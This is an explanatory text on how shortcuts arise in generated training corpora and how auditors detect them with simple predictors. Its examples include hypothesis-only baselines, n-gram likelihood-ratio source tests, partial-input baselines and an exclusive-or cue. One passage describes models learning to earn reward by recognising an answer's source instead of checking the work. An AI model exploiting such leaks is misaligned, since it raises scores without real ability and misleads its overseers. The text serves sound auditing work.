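# Detecting Shortcuts in Generated Training Data with Simple Predictors

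## How generated training data acquires shortcuts

In machine learning, a shortcut is a decision rule that gives the right answers on the training data without the skill that the data's builders wanted to teach. Training data that a program has written in whole or in part is open to shortcuts because it often combines text from different sources, such as a human author and a language model, or a model that answers correctly and another that makes mistakes. If the texts differ in some trivial way, a model trained on them can learn that difference instead of the skill.

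Suppose a teacher wants her pupils to learn to check long division. She makes a worksheet by photocopying correct workings from the textbook and writing out faulty ones herself in blue ink. A pupil notices that the blue workings are always wrong and gets full marks without checking any of the division. The textbook and the teacher are the two *sources*. A source is the process that produced a piece of data, which may be a person, a particular model, a template or a rule. Checking each step of the division is the *intended mechanism*, the way of reaching the answer that the worksheet was meant to teach. The ink colour is a *cue*, a feature that correlates with the source or the label but plays no part in the intended mechanism. The pupil's *shortcut* is to mark blue workings wrong and the rest correct, which works on this worksheet but fails if the teacher photocopies a faulty working.

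Papers differ in what they mean by "shortcut". *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the word to mean decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ho, Meissner and colleagues, 2022) uses it to mean the correlations in the data that make such rules possible. Separate words for the two are useful because a correlation can exist in a corpus without any model relying on it.

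### Why a good test score does not reveal a shortcut

A classifier is a program that assigns each example to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "correct" and "faulty". It computes a score for each class from features of the example (its words, its length, the pixels of an image) and picks the class with the highest score. During training, an algorithm compares these choices with the known labels and adjusts the classifier to reduce its errors. The classifier can therefore come to rely on any feature that reduces its errors, whether or not the builder intended it to.

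To check whether a classifier has merely memorised its examples, researchers set aside part of the data before training and score the classifier on this held-out part. They usually split the data at random, so the held-out examples come from the same process as the training examples and contain the same cues. A classifier that relies on those cues can score well on the held-out examples too.

Geirhos and colleagues showed the consequence in a toy example, where they trained a small neural network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer matched shape. At least three rules fit the training pictures: classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels,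 since the moons were smaller. These rules give the same answers on held-out pictures of the same kind, so testing on more of them would not show which rule the network had learned.

Reading through the corpus is not much help either. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, point out that people reason about examples one at a time, whereas patterns left by the collection process show only in aggregate. For example, a reader might have to count the openings of thousands of proofs to see that faulty ones begin with "Clearly" three times as often as correct ones.

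### Clever Hans and the hypothesis-only models

The classic demonstration of a shortcut involved Hans, a horse that belonged to a Mr. von Osten in Berlin. In the early 1900s, Hans seemed able to add, read and keep track of the calendar, answering by tapping a hoof. In 1907, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported the tests that explained the performance in *Clever Hans*. He first varied what the questioner knew. Hans correctly tapped the number on a card in 8% of 49 tests when nobody present could see it, and in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew it. Pfungst then varied what the horse could see. With large blinders on, Hans answered correctly in 6% of the 35 tests in which the questioner was out of his sight, and in 89% of the 56 in which he could see the questioner.

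The horse was responding to posture. After asking a question, people bent forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. At the right count they jerked their heads up slightly without knowing it, and Hans stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements on purpose. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4, stayed bent over until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six tests of this kind gave the same result.

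An experiment that withholds information has to withhold it completely. An earlier round of 108 tests, with smaller blinders, was much less clear because in 39 of them nobody could be sure whether Hans had peered over the edge. He was right in 72% of these doubtful cases. Von Osten counted them as tests without sight, which would have suggested that the horse needed no visual signs at all.

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether a premise entails a second sentence, the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. In 2018, two research groups trained classifiers on the hypothesis alone. Without the premise, a classifier should do no better than chance. On SNLI, a dataset of about 550,000 premise-hypothesis pairs, chance is 34.3%, the score for always choosing the most common of the three labels. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta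 and colleagues, 2018) reported 67.0% on SNLI with an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a sentence as a bag of words and word pairs. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) reported 69.0% with a neural model, and scores above the most-common-label baseline on six of the ten datasets tested.

The clues came from how people wrote the hypotheses. Crowd workers saw a premise and had to write one hypothesis for each label. To contradict a premise, they tended to negate something. For the neutral label, they often added a purpose ("to help provide for her family"), and for entailment they made the premise vaguer, for example by replacing "dog" with "animal". Length was also a clue. Gururangan and colleagues found that half of the hypotheses with twelve or more tokens were neutral. They suspected that the instructions had primed the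 workers, since the example in the guidelines contained both "animals outdoors" and "to catch a stick".

They also tested three models that were given the full problem. The best scored 93.4% on the test examples that the hypothesis-only classifier had solved and 72.7% on the rest. That gap suggests the model relied on the clues, though some of the remaining examples may simply be harder. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) reports that hypothesis-only models still did well on SNLI and its successor MultiNLI, but poorly on the paper's new dataset. In the later rounds of that dataset, however, a model given the full problem did little better than a hypothesis-only model, so the low hypothesis-only scores may be partly due to the difficulty of the examples.

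### How builders put a generated corpus together

People wrote the sentences in SNLI. Builders of generated corpora use programs to write some or all of the text, in three common ways.

A language model can write the examples in a dataset. For instance, a dataset builder might ask a model for ten thousand algebra problems with solutions, and ask it to put an error in half of them. JOCI, one of the ten datasets Poliak and colleagues studied, used an earlier, related method in which automatic systems produced the hypotheses and crowd workers then judged how likely each one was.

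Rules and templates can also generate examples without a language model, by filling slots in a fixed sentence or editing an existing one. Another of the ten datasets, SPR, was built from annotations about the roles that people and things play in a sentence, which general templates turned into inference problems.

Shortcuts can also arise when a dataset's builder pairs generated text with human text. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) examined MedHallu, a medical benchmark that pairs a reference conclusion with a false answer from a model. *Halluscoring 2026* (2026) describes an Arabic corpus of 4,000 questions with model-generated answers and expert-verified references. The corpus's builders also wrote five wrong options per question by hand, matching the style of the correct option closely to make superficial cues less useful. Few cues disappear without this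 kind of work, which builders have to plan before they create the data.

### Where the cues come from

Some cues come from how texts were collected and formatted rather than how they were written. For example, a team might take correct proofs from scanned textbooks and faulty proofs straight from a model's interface. If the scans keep a hyphen wherever a word broke across two lines, stray hyphens will mark the correct proofs. In *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026) found a real case in collections of scientific abstracts, where the human texts had kept the line breaks of their source files and most of the generated ones were a single unbroken block. These cues are the easiest to overlook because many programs display both versions identically.

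The generator's style also includes its wording. For example, a large model might supply the correct solutions and a small one the faulty solutions, and the large model might often write "Let us denote" where the small one writes "So we get". Cleaning up the line breaks would not remove this difference. Whether it counts as a cue depends on what the corpus is for. Voznyuk and Grabovoy regard a gap in average word length between human and machine prose as a legitimate signal, and it is one for a program meant to detect machine prose, but the same gap would be a cue in a corpus meant to teach proof-checking.

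Templates repeat the same wording across many examples. A program might write logic puzzles from forty sentence frames, and the frame "Everyone except ... has a key" might happen to occur only in puzzles whose answer is "no". A model can then memorise which frame goes with which answer. The held-out puzzles use the same forty frames, so the memorised pairings work on them too.

The fourth origin is the sampling rule that creates the labels, which can leave a cue even when every example has the same format and wording. For example, a program might generate sums for a model to mark as true or false. It draws two numbers between 1 and 100, then prints their correct total for the true cases and a random wrong number between 1 and 100 for the false ones. Every total above 100 is therefore true, so a model can mark a good share of the sums correctly without adding. Human writers can also follow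 such a rule. *HypoNLI* (2020) attributes the hypothesis-only bias to the requirement that annotators write each sentence to fit a label they had already received.

Two rule-built datasets in the study by Poliak and colleagues show that shortcuts depend on the details of how the sentences are made. In FN+, the builders made non-entailed sentences by replacing a word with one that crowd workers had rejected as a paraphrase. Some of the resulting sentences were ungrammatical, such as "That is the way the system creations", so bad grammar became a clue to the label. The hypothesis-only model scored 61.1% on FN+, compared with 57.5% for always guessing the most common label. In DPR, the builders replaced a pronoun with either the right or the wrong noun, so sentences with either label were made by the same operation. Poliak and colleagues expected this design to favour a hypothesis-only model,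 because the hypothesis repeats nearly all of the premise, but the model did no better than the baseline.

### Two kinds of harm

A cue to an answer's source does direct damage when the source also reveals whether the answer is correct. If every correct solution comes from one model and every faulty solution from another, a model in training can tell them apart by recognising the author, without checking the work. Training reinforces whatever earns the reward (the score that a training procedure gives for a right answer), so the model may never learn to check anything. MedHallu has this structure, with one source for the true answers and another for the false. Namjoo and colleagues warn that training on benchmarks with such leaks could raise a model's score without improving its abilities, and without anybody knowing. The form of an answer can also be a cue. In HaluEval, a collection of faithful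 and hallucinated answers, the faithful ones are mostly short names and the hallucinated ones long sentences, according to *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026).

A shortcut also does not have to match the label perfectly. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-ray scans but performed surprisingly poorly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the image, and predicted pneumonia using that hospital's usual rate of the disease.

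The other harm can occur even when the labels are perfectly balanced across the sources. The model learns the behaviour but ties it to features typical of generated data. Suppose a company wants its assistant to ask a question back whenever a request is ambiguous. A language model writes all the practice requests, in full sentences with tidy punctuation, and the rest of the training data consists of ordinary messages that the assistant answers straight away. The assistant may learn to ask back only when a request is both ambiguous and tidily written. It would then pass tests on more generated requests, but if a customer typed "can u fix the thing from before", it would guess what they meant instead of asking. This is roughly like an image classifier that recognises cows on grass but misses them on a beach.

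The closest measurements to this second harm are of detectors of machine-written text, which classify documents rather than write answers. Voznyuk and Grabovoy trained detectors on the abstracts with telltale line breaks and tested them on collections without that difference. The detectors averaged 0.33 on macro-F1, a score between 0 and 1 that weighs both classes equally. Giving every document the same label would score as well on balanced data. With the formatting evened out before training, the average rose to 0.65. Much of what the detectors had learned therefore depended on the line breaks. A language model trained on similar data could plausibly pick up the same dependence, but these figures do not measure how often that happens.

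## Simple predictors and what their success or failure shows

The hypothesis-only classifiers of 2018 exposed cues because they lacked something the task required. An auditor can apply the same idea to a generated corpus by training a *weak predictor*, a classifier with little capacity, or by giving a stronger classifier only part of each text, and then measuring how well it does on held-out examples. If a classifier that cannot add can still identify faulty additions, it must be using a cue other than the arithmetic.

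### A toy corpus of derivations

Suppose a builder wants to teach a model to recognise faulty arithmetic. She collects 10,000 derivations, each of which adds up ten three-digit numbers in nine lines. A typical line is "412 + 305, then we get 717", and the next line starts from 717. Half of the derivations come from a generator that makes no mistakes, and the other half come from one that gets at least one line wrong in every derivation. She wants the model to check each line by redoing the addition.

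Both generators write either "then we get" or "then we have", with equal probability, in each of the first eight lines. In the last line they write "so we get" or "so we have", and "so we get" happens to appear in 80% of the unreliable derivations and 20% of the reliable ones. Anyone who labels a derivation unreliable if it contains "so we get", and reliable otherwise, will be right 80% of the time without checking the arithmetic.

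### Surface features and word counts

The most restricted predictor uses a simple rule to combine a handful of surface features, such as a text's length, punctuation rate and number of line breaks. Logistic regression, for example, multiplies each feature by a learned weight, adds the results and turns the total into a probability. Such a predictor can find differences in formatting, like the line breaks in the scientific abstracts described earlier, and broad differences in style, but it has no access to the words themselves. On the toy corpus it would do little better than guessing, since both generators write nine lines of the same form.

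*When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (Xin, 2026) shows how much surface features can miss. It examines GooseReason-0.7M, a corpus of 700,000 multiple-choice questions. For each question, the corpus's builders cut a passage out of a real document and asked a language model for plausible but wrong replacements, so the right option is always original text and the wrong ones are generated. Xin trained two classifiers on five surface features, including the share of rare words and the variation in sentence length. The better one reached an AUROC of 0.562 overall, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

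On the questions about code, logistic regression scored 0.503. In all ten of these questions that Xin read, the wrong option differed from the right one by a single token, such as ">" instead of "<". Such a change barely affects the share of rare words or the length of a sentence. The other classifier, which used decision trees, scored 0.416 on code. Xin takes this as a lack of signal, although reversing the classifier's rankings would give 0.584, the same as its score on mathematics.

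A *bag of words* gives the predictor more information by recording how often each word occurs in a text, but it discards the order. These counts can reveal words that a generator overuses, and an auditor can also count pairs of neighbouring words to catch short phrases. But single-word counts alone cannot show whether a sum is correct, because "3 + 4 = 7" and "3 + 7 = 4" contain the same numbers and symbols.

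It is not much use on the toy phrase either. The words "get" and "have" also appear at random in the other eight lines, so the best available rule is to call a derivation unreliable when "get" outnumbers "have". If the derivation ends with "so we get", this happens when at least four of the other eight lines contain "get", which has a probability of about 0.64. The probability falls to 0.36 if it ends with "so we have". The rule catches 0.8 × 0.64 + 0.2 × 0.36, or 58%, of the unreliable derivations, and by symmetry it correctly classifies 58% of the reliable ones.

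Text from real generators usually differs from human text in many words at once, so classifiers based on simple counts can detect it very well. In *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints*, McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues (2024) separated human from machine text with simple classifiers that used short word sequences and parts of speech. The classifiers also worked well on kinds of text they had not been trained on. The paper attributes this result to slight differences in how often the models used certain words and grammatical forms. A classifier can combine hundreds of these differences, each too small to identify a text on its own.

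### The n-gram source test

An n-gram model estimates the probability of each token by counting how often it follows the few tokens before it. If "so we" occurs 5,000 times in a set of texts and "get" follows it 4,000 times, the model gives "get" a probability of 0.8 after "so we". The model is a *local predictor* because it uses only a window of *w* tokens, made up of the token it is predicting and the *w* − 1 before it.

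To find out whether two sources A and B differ, an auditor fits one n-gram model to training texts from each. She then scores every held-out text by adding up, over its tokens,

S = Σ [ log p_A(token | previous *w* − 1 tokens) − log p_B(token | previous *w* − 1 tokens) ]

A positive total means the text is more probable under A's model than under B's, so she attributes it to A. The share of correct attributions measures how well a window of *w* tokens separates the sources.

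The method has long been used for other purposes. *Intelligent Selection of Language Model Training Data* (Moore and Lewis, 2010) selects training sentences suited to a specialised field by comparing each sentence's cross-entropy (the average of −log p over its tokens) under a specialised and a general model. *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection* (2019) uses the same sum as above, with small neural networks in place of counts, to detect requests that a dialogue system was not built to handle. Theory also gives a reason to prefer this score. *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) explains, for machine-text detection, that a test based on the likelihood ratio achieves the best possible accuracy at a given rate of false alarms. That guarantee requires the true probabilities, which an n-gram model only approximates.

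In the toy corpus, let A be the unreliable generator and B the reliable one. The auditor replaces every number with the same placeholder, so the test depends only on the wording, and sets *w* to 3. After "then we", both models assign "get" and "have" a probability of 0.5, so the difference in log probability is zero. After "so we", the unreliable model assigns "get" a probability of 0.8 and the reliable model assigns it 0.2, a difference of log 0.8 − log 0.2 = log 4, or about 1.39. For "have", the difference is −1.39. Every other token contributes zero, so each derivation scores either 1.39 or −1.39. A score of log 4 corresponds to odds of 4 to 1 that the unreliable generator wrote the text, and the test is right 80% of the time.

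Since the score is a sum, the auditor can also look up which tokens produced it. Here a single word accounts for the entire score and leads her to the phrase. *A Likelihood Ratio based Domain Adaptation Method for E2E Models* (2022) ranks phrases similarly, using the difference of log probabilities for each n-gram to find expressions that a speech recogniser would otherwise miss. On a corpus with many small differences, a ranked list is often more useful than the overall accuracy because the builder can see from it what to fix.

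### Finding the range of a cue

The auditor can find out how many tokens a cue spans by repeating the test with larger windows. With *w* = 1, the n-gram models use only single-word frequencies, and on the toy corpus they do no better than the bag of words, at 58%. Accuracy is still 58% at *w* = 2, because "we get" also occurs at random in the first eight lines. At *w* = 3 the window includes "so", and accuracy rises to 80%, where it stays for larger windows. This shows that the cue is three tokens long and that longer windows give these models nothing further to use.

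In practice, the windows must stay small. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word sequences, and most sequences in a held-out text will not have appeared in training. Smoothing, which reserves a little probability for unseen sequences, keeps the score finite but cannot supply the missing counts. If accuracy starts to fall as *w* rises, the likely reason is too little training data.

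Some cues are pairs of words separated by other words. *ShortcutLens* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) searches for these directly, using patterns made of either one word or two words with a fixed number of others between them. It ranks patterns by coverage, the number of examples a pattern matches, and productivity, the share of those examples that have the most common label among them. In the toy corpus, "so we get" has a coverage of 5,000 derivations and a productivity of 80%.

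An auditor can also truncate the texts to different numbers of tokens. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, training a neural classifier to tell which of five chat models from 2024 had written each response. With only the first token, the classifier was around 50% accurate, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy rose as it received more tokens and began to level off after 256. Trimming only the opening words would therefore remove one strong cue and leave many others.

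### Partial-input baselines

Using only surface features, word counts or n-grams limits what a predictor can learn from a text. A partial-input baseline instead receives only part of each example, but the model can be as powerful as the auditor likes. The auditor removes a component from every example, trains a new model from scratch on what is left, and tests it on held-out examples with the same component removed.

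For the toy corpus, the natural choice is to remove the numbers. Even an expert mathematician could not find the mistake in "[number] + [number], then we get [number]", so if a model trained on these blanked-out derivations does better than chance, it must be using a cue. Unlike an n-gram model, it can also find cues that span the whole text. It cannot find cues in the numbers themselves, such as a tendency for wrong totals to end in zero, or cues that depend on how the numbers and the wording go together.

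Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, applied the method to bAbI, a set of 20 reading tasks that a program generated from templates with a vocabulary of only 150 words. Each example has a passage, a question and an answer. They tested the question alone by replacing the passage with a random one, and the passage alone by replacing the question with a random one. On task 18, their model reached 91% with only the question and 93% with both. With only the passage, it scored above 50% on 14 of the 20 tasks and reached 100% on task 20, the same as with both.

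The comparison with the full input means little if the model is poor at using the full input. On bAbI's task 3, the same model scored 60% from the passage alone but only 39% with the question included, a drop that reflects the model's weakness more than the nature of the task.

In the Children's Book Test, a program removes a word from a sentence in a book, and a model must fill it in after reading the 20 sentences before it. Kaushik and Lipton found that when the missing word was a name, one model did about as well with only the last of those 20 sentences (22.8%) as with all of them (22.6%), though it did worse when the word was a common noun (24.8% against 31.6%). However, a different model with the full passage found the missing name in 74.9% of cases, so the first model may have been unable to use the other 19 sentences. An auditor would have to repeat the comparison with the stronger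 model to show that those sentences are unnecessary.

An auditor can remove a small or large part of each example. Ho and colleagues list studies in which a model received only one paragraph for questions that were supposed to require at least two, and others in which it received only the first few words of the question. In both cases, the models still answered many examples correctly.

### Small neural networks

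The least restricted weak predictor is a neural network that receives the entire text but has few layers or few units. An auditor can also stop training a larger network early, when it has fit only the patterns that are easiest to learn. Such networks can combine cues in ways that a weighted sum cannot, and they do not need a list of features prepared in advance. Their weakness as an audit tool is that nobody can say exactly what they are unable to compute. A very small network will probably fail to add three-digit numbers, but a slightly larger one might learn to check the last digit of each total. Checking the last digit is part of the intended mechanism and would be enough to catch most random mistakes.

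In *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021) propose using a small network to warn of possible shortcuts. They argue that an easy solution to a problem engineers have failed to solve for decades is unlikely to be a real one. If a low-capacity network does nearly as well as a large one, the large one may have learned a shortcut too.

One experiment used images of handwritten digits whose colour revealed the digit. A one-layer classifier scored 0.970 on new coloured digits and a 56-layer network scored 0.999, a gap of only 0.029. The suspicion of a shortcut was justified, because the large network's accuracy dropped to 0.384 on digits without the colours. A second experiment found a similar pattern after giving each of 200 classes of small photographs its own texture. The small network scored 0.701 on the textured photographs and the large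 one scored 0.880, but both scored below 1% on ordinary photographs.

### When success reveals a shortcut

A predictor's success shows that its input contains information about the label. This success is evidence of a shortcut only if the intended mechanism needs information or computation that the predictor lacks. Jin and colleagues describe a team that reasoned this way. The team had built a Chinese test of spatial reasoning by replacing words like "inside" with words like "outside" and asking annotators whether the result still made sense. When simple models reached human level, the team judged this unreasonable for such a difficult task and began to look for cues.

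The argument is strongest when the predictor lacks necessary information. For example, a predictor without access to the numbers cannot work out which derivations are faulty, however much computing power it has. When the predictor has all the information and supposedly lacks only the ability to use it, the argument relies on the auditor's judgement of the task's difficulty, which may be wrong.

A simple predictor can also score well by using a legitimate signal, as it did in the digit experiment by Dagaev and colleagues. On the original digits, which have no colour cue, the same one-layer classifier scored 0.908 by learning which pixels tend to be dark in each digit. The large network scored 0.996, a gap of 0.088, compared with 0.029 on the coloured digits. An auditor who did not already know about the colours would have had trouble telling that only one of these gaps was a warning. The photographs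 were a much better test because the legitimate task was far too hard for the small network, which scored 0.085 on the original images and 0.701 once the textures were added.

An n-gram model can also score highly on the source test by detecting actual mistakes. Suppose the derivations in the toy corpus consisted of single-digit multiplications, such as "7 × 8, then we get 54", and the auditor left the numbers in. There are only 81 such products, so with 5,000 derivations of nine lines each, each source would contain every product several hundred times. With a window of eight tokens, counting the comma, the model for the reliable generator would learn that "7 × 8, then we get" is always followed by 56, while the model for the unreliable one would learn that it is sometimes followed by 54. This cannot happen to any significant extent in the original corpus, because there are 810,000 ways to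 pick the first two numbers alone and few of the sums recur.

To tell the two situations apart, the auditor has to check which tokens contributed most to the prediction. These would be "54" in one case and "get" in the other. She can also put the placeholders back and rerun the test. If accuracy falls to chance, the signal was in the numbers, though they could still contain a cue of their own.

### Why failure proves less

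A weak predictor's failure shows only that this predictor did not learn a usable cue from this much training data. The corpus may still contain a cue that a larger model will learn easily.

Suppose the builder has evened out the use of "so we get" and produced the corpus in two batches of equal size, each with as many faulty derivations as correct ones. In the first batch, the faulty derivations open with "First" and the correct ones with "Start". In the second, she swaps the opening words, hoping to cancel out the difference. But she also changes a formatting setting between the batches, so every derivation in the second batch ends with a full stop and none in the first does.

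| Opens with "First" | Ends with a full stop | Label |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | faulty |
| no | no | correct |
| yes | yes | correct |
| no | yes | faulty |

A derivation is faulty if it opens with "First" or ends with a full stop, but not both, a relation called *exclusive-or*. Half of the derivations that open with "First" are faulty, and so are half of those that end with a full stop, so a predictor that uses only one of these features gets 50% accuracy, while one that uses both gets 100%.

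A linear model, such as logistic regression, cannot classify all four rows correctly even when given both cues. Let *a* be 1 if a derivation opens with "First" and 0 otherwise, and let *b* be 1 if it ends with a full stop and 0 otherwise. A linear model computes a score *c* + *ua* + *vb* and calls the derivation faulty if the score is positive. To get every row right, it would need *c* + *u* and *c* + *v* to be positive, and *c* and *c* + *u* + *v* to be negative. Adding the first two expressions shows that 2*c* + *u* + *v* must be positive, but adding the other two shows that the same sum must be negative, so no choice of weights works. A linear rule can get at most three of the four rows right. With equal numbers of derivations in each row, logistic regression does worse, because its best fit sets both weights to zero and gives every derivation a 50% chance of being faulty.

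An auditor who suspects the problem can easily fix it by adding the product *ab* as a third feature. The score *a* + *b* − 2*ab* is then 1 for the faulty rows and 0 for the correct ones. A small network with a hidden layer can learn the combination without this feature. An n-gram model would not find it, because the first word and the final full stop are about 80 tokens apart.

Feng and colleagues built traps of this sort into SNLI to test partial-input baselines. For one dataset, they made three copies of each example, gave each copy a different label and replaced the premise with the name of that label. A hypothesis-only model receives the same sentence with three different labels and can only guess, while a model that also receives the premise can find the answer there. A premise-only baseline would have caught this, so for another dataset they split the answer between a code word in the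 premise and another in the hypothesis. For instance, A in the premise meant entailment if the hypothesis contained B, neutral if it contained D, and contradiction if it contained F. Each code word occurred with all three labels, so neither sentence alone gave the answer, as in exclusive-or but with three labels instead of two.

These datasets prove that a partial-input baseline can miss a trivial pattern. To see whether real data contains such patterns, Feng and colleagues took a hypothesis-only model that scored 70.1% on the unmodified SNLI. When they gave it one more word, the last noun of the premise, its accuracy rose to 74.6%. Researchers had been treating the 29.9% of examples that the original model got wrong as "hard", and the 4.5-point gain amounts to 15% of them.

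One of those examples has the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", and the extra noun is "camera". A reader couldn't infer from "camera" that the boy is not crying. But in the training data, premises that end in "camera" often describe people smiling for a photograph, and the corresponding hypotheses about crying are contradictions. Feng and colleagues regard all such information as an artefact, because the noun alone seems useless to people. That may be slightly too strict. In another of their examples, the noun is "train", taken from "toy train", and the hypothesis says that a boy is playing with toys. "Train" is at least weak evidence for that, so part of the 15% could come from a legitimate signal.

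A classifier's score can also be middling even when the sources differ greatly. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) points out that two datasets may draw on the same sources in different proportions. If one dataset takes 60% of its texts from a first generator and 40% from a second, and the other does the reverse, a classifier that recognises the generators perfectly will name the right dataset only 60% of the time.

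Auditors can make a failure more informative by checking that the predictor would have found a cue if one existed. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a pipeline for generating legal training texts in which a classifier trained on surface features, such as length or the presence of a phrase, must not predict the labels better than it would predict randomly shuffled ones. The pipeline also plants cues to verify that the test can detect them. In the toy corpus, an auditor could add a rare word to 60% of the faulty derivations and 40% of the correct ones and check whether her predictor detects it. This test only covers the kind of cue she plants. A predictor that detects the rare word might still miss an exclusive-or, and some traits of a generator can pass to a model trained on its text without any visible cue.

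### What a stronger predictor adds

The obvious response to a failed test is to use a stronger predictor. Sun and colleagues show how much this can add in their study of five chat models, where they ran the same task with different amounts of access to the text. Guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Only markdown formatting, such as headers and bullet points | 73.1% |
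| Weighted counts of words and word pairs (logistic regression) | 85.5% |
| Words in random order | 88.9% |
| Words in the right order, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The full text | 97.1% |

All rows except the third come from the same large neural classifier, so they mostly show the effect of removing information. The third row comes from logistic regression, a much simpler model. On text without punctuation or formatting, it came within ten points of the large classifier.

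The gap in accuracy between predictors can be wider when the sources have less distinctive habits. Sun and colleagues also tested four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. These models use little formatting and fewer stock phrases. A classifier built on BERT, a language model from 2018, identified the source model 66.0% of the time, while one built on a much newer model reached 87.3%. An auditor who used only the older classifier would have underestimated how easily the sources could be told apart.

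Using weak predictors to clean a dataset can lead to the same problem. Feng and colleagues recount how the makers of SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset, chose wrong answers that partial-input and rule-of-thumb classifiers could not distinguish from the right ones. BERT, which received the full input, then solved the dataset easily. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign that the filtering had made the dataset just difficult enough to defeat the filters. BERT may also have simply been better at the task, and its score alone is not enough to determine which explanation is right.

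That ambiguity is one drawback of a stronger predictor. A model that can add three-digit numbers could separate the toy sources perfectly by doing what the corpus was meant to teach, so its success would not show whether the sources contain cues. Removing the numbers would make the test informative again, but many tasks have no component that an auditor can remove so cleanly.

Large neural classifiers are also harder to interpret. Logistic regression gives each word or phrase a weight, and sorting the weights produces a readable list of cues. Sun and colleagues found "certainly", "such as" and "overall" near the top for ChatGPT, and "according to" and "based on" for Claude. A large neural classifier has no such list, so to find out what theirs was using, Sun and colleagues had to shuffle the words, strip the formatting and retrain it each time. They also asked another language model to describe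 how the responses differed.

A strong predictor can also make it harder to find the individual examples that contain a cue. In another experiment, Dagaev and colleagues added a short coloured line to 30% of the training images in each of two classes, red for one class and blue for the other. They then tried to identify the marked images from how confidently a network classified each one. With a small network, they correctly sorted 91.5% of the images into marked and unmarked, averaged over 45 pairs of classes, because the network was confident about the marked images and few others. With a large network, they sorted 70.0% correctly, the same as if they had assumed that no image was marked.

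## Measuring how well the sources can be separated

The result of an audit depends on the sources and on the auditor's choices, such as which texts she holds out and how many predictors she tries. She can keep those choices from shaping the result by working in a fixed order and making most of them before she sees any scores.

### The audit step by step

1. Choose the predictor and its features, and decide what score will count as a problem.
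2. Balance the classes by drawing the same number of texts from each source.
3. Split the texts into a training part and a held-out part, keeping related texts together.
4. Fit the predictor to the training part.
5. Score the predictor on the held-out part.
6. Compute an interval that shows how far chance could have moved the score.
7. Find out which features produced the result.

An auditor who sees a score of 0.56 before setting a limit can easily convince herself that only scores of 0.57 or higher are a problem. Choosing the predictor in advance matters for the same reason. Namjoo and colleagues used the same predictor on all 14 benchmarks they audited, so readers can compare the scores across benchmarks. It was a logistic regression on six features of an answer, including its word count and its number of negations. However, a feature list designed for one benchmark may miss the cues in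 another.

The auditor should balance the number of texts from each source, because a predictor could otherwise reach 90% accuracy by always naming the source that wrote 90% of the texts. Nothing else should be balanced. If one source wrote mostly about geometry and the other about algebra, a model trained on the texts could learn that difference, and balancing the topics only for the audit would hide it.

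Fitting includes everything the predictor takes from the data, such as its vocabulary or the average length used to scale a feature. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, an audit of a widely used fake-news corpus, Verma (2026) computed the word weights from the training articles alone, because weights based on the whole corpus would have leaked information about the test articles into training.

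With a small corpus, the auditor can use cross-validation instead of a single split. She divides the texts into, say, five parts, trains a predictor on four and scores the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been scored. Each text's score then comes from a predictor that did not train on it.

### Why related texts must stay together

The corpus that Verma studied contains 6,251 duplicate articles. After a simple random split, 19.4% of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training set. A classifier that memorized the labels of those articles and guessed on the rest would score 19.4% plus half of the remaining 80.6%, or about 60%, even if the sources did not differ.

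Duplicates made little difference to Verma's scores. Removing them, along with a topic field and a news agency's name, lowered F1 (a score that balances missed fakes against false alarms) only from 0.9935 to 0.9814, because the publishers' styles still differed so much. Duplicates are a greater danger in a corpus with weak cues, where an inflated score of 60% would look like a real difference between the sources. Deleting exact copies is not enough for generated data, since a generator may write the same derivation many times with one number changed. The auditor has to group such near-duplicates and keep each group entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set.

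Templates cause a similar problem. If two programs write logic puzzles from different sentence frames, a predictor can score perfectly after a random split by memorising the frames. If the auditor instead holds out whole frames, the predictor has to find something that one program's frames share, and it may do no better than chance. Both scores are useful if she labels the first as a test of whether a model could memorise the frames and the second as a test of whether the programs differ in a more general way.

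Splitting paired answers between the training and held-out parts usually lowers the predictor's score. Many benchmarks give a correct and an incorrect answer to each question, and the two share a topic. Suppose "Carrots contain vitamin A" is in the training part, labelled correct, and "Carrots let people see in the dark" is in the held-out part. A predictor that has learned to associate "carrots" with correct answers will get the second one wrong. With hundreds of pairs split this way, its accuracy can fall below 50%, hiding a real cue. Namjoo and colleagues avoided this by keeping both answers to a question in the same part.

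### Accuracy and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of held-out texts that the predictor assigns to the right class. It depends on a cut-off. With logistic regression, for example, the auditor usually assigns a text to the first class if the predicted probability of that class is above 0.5.

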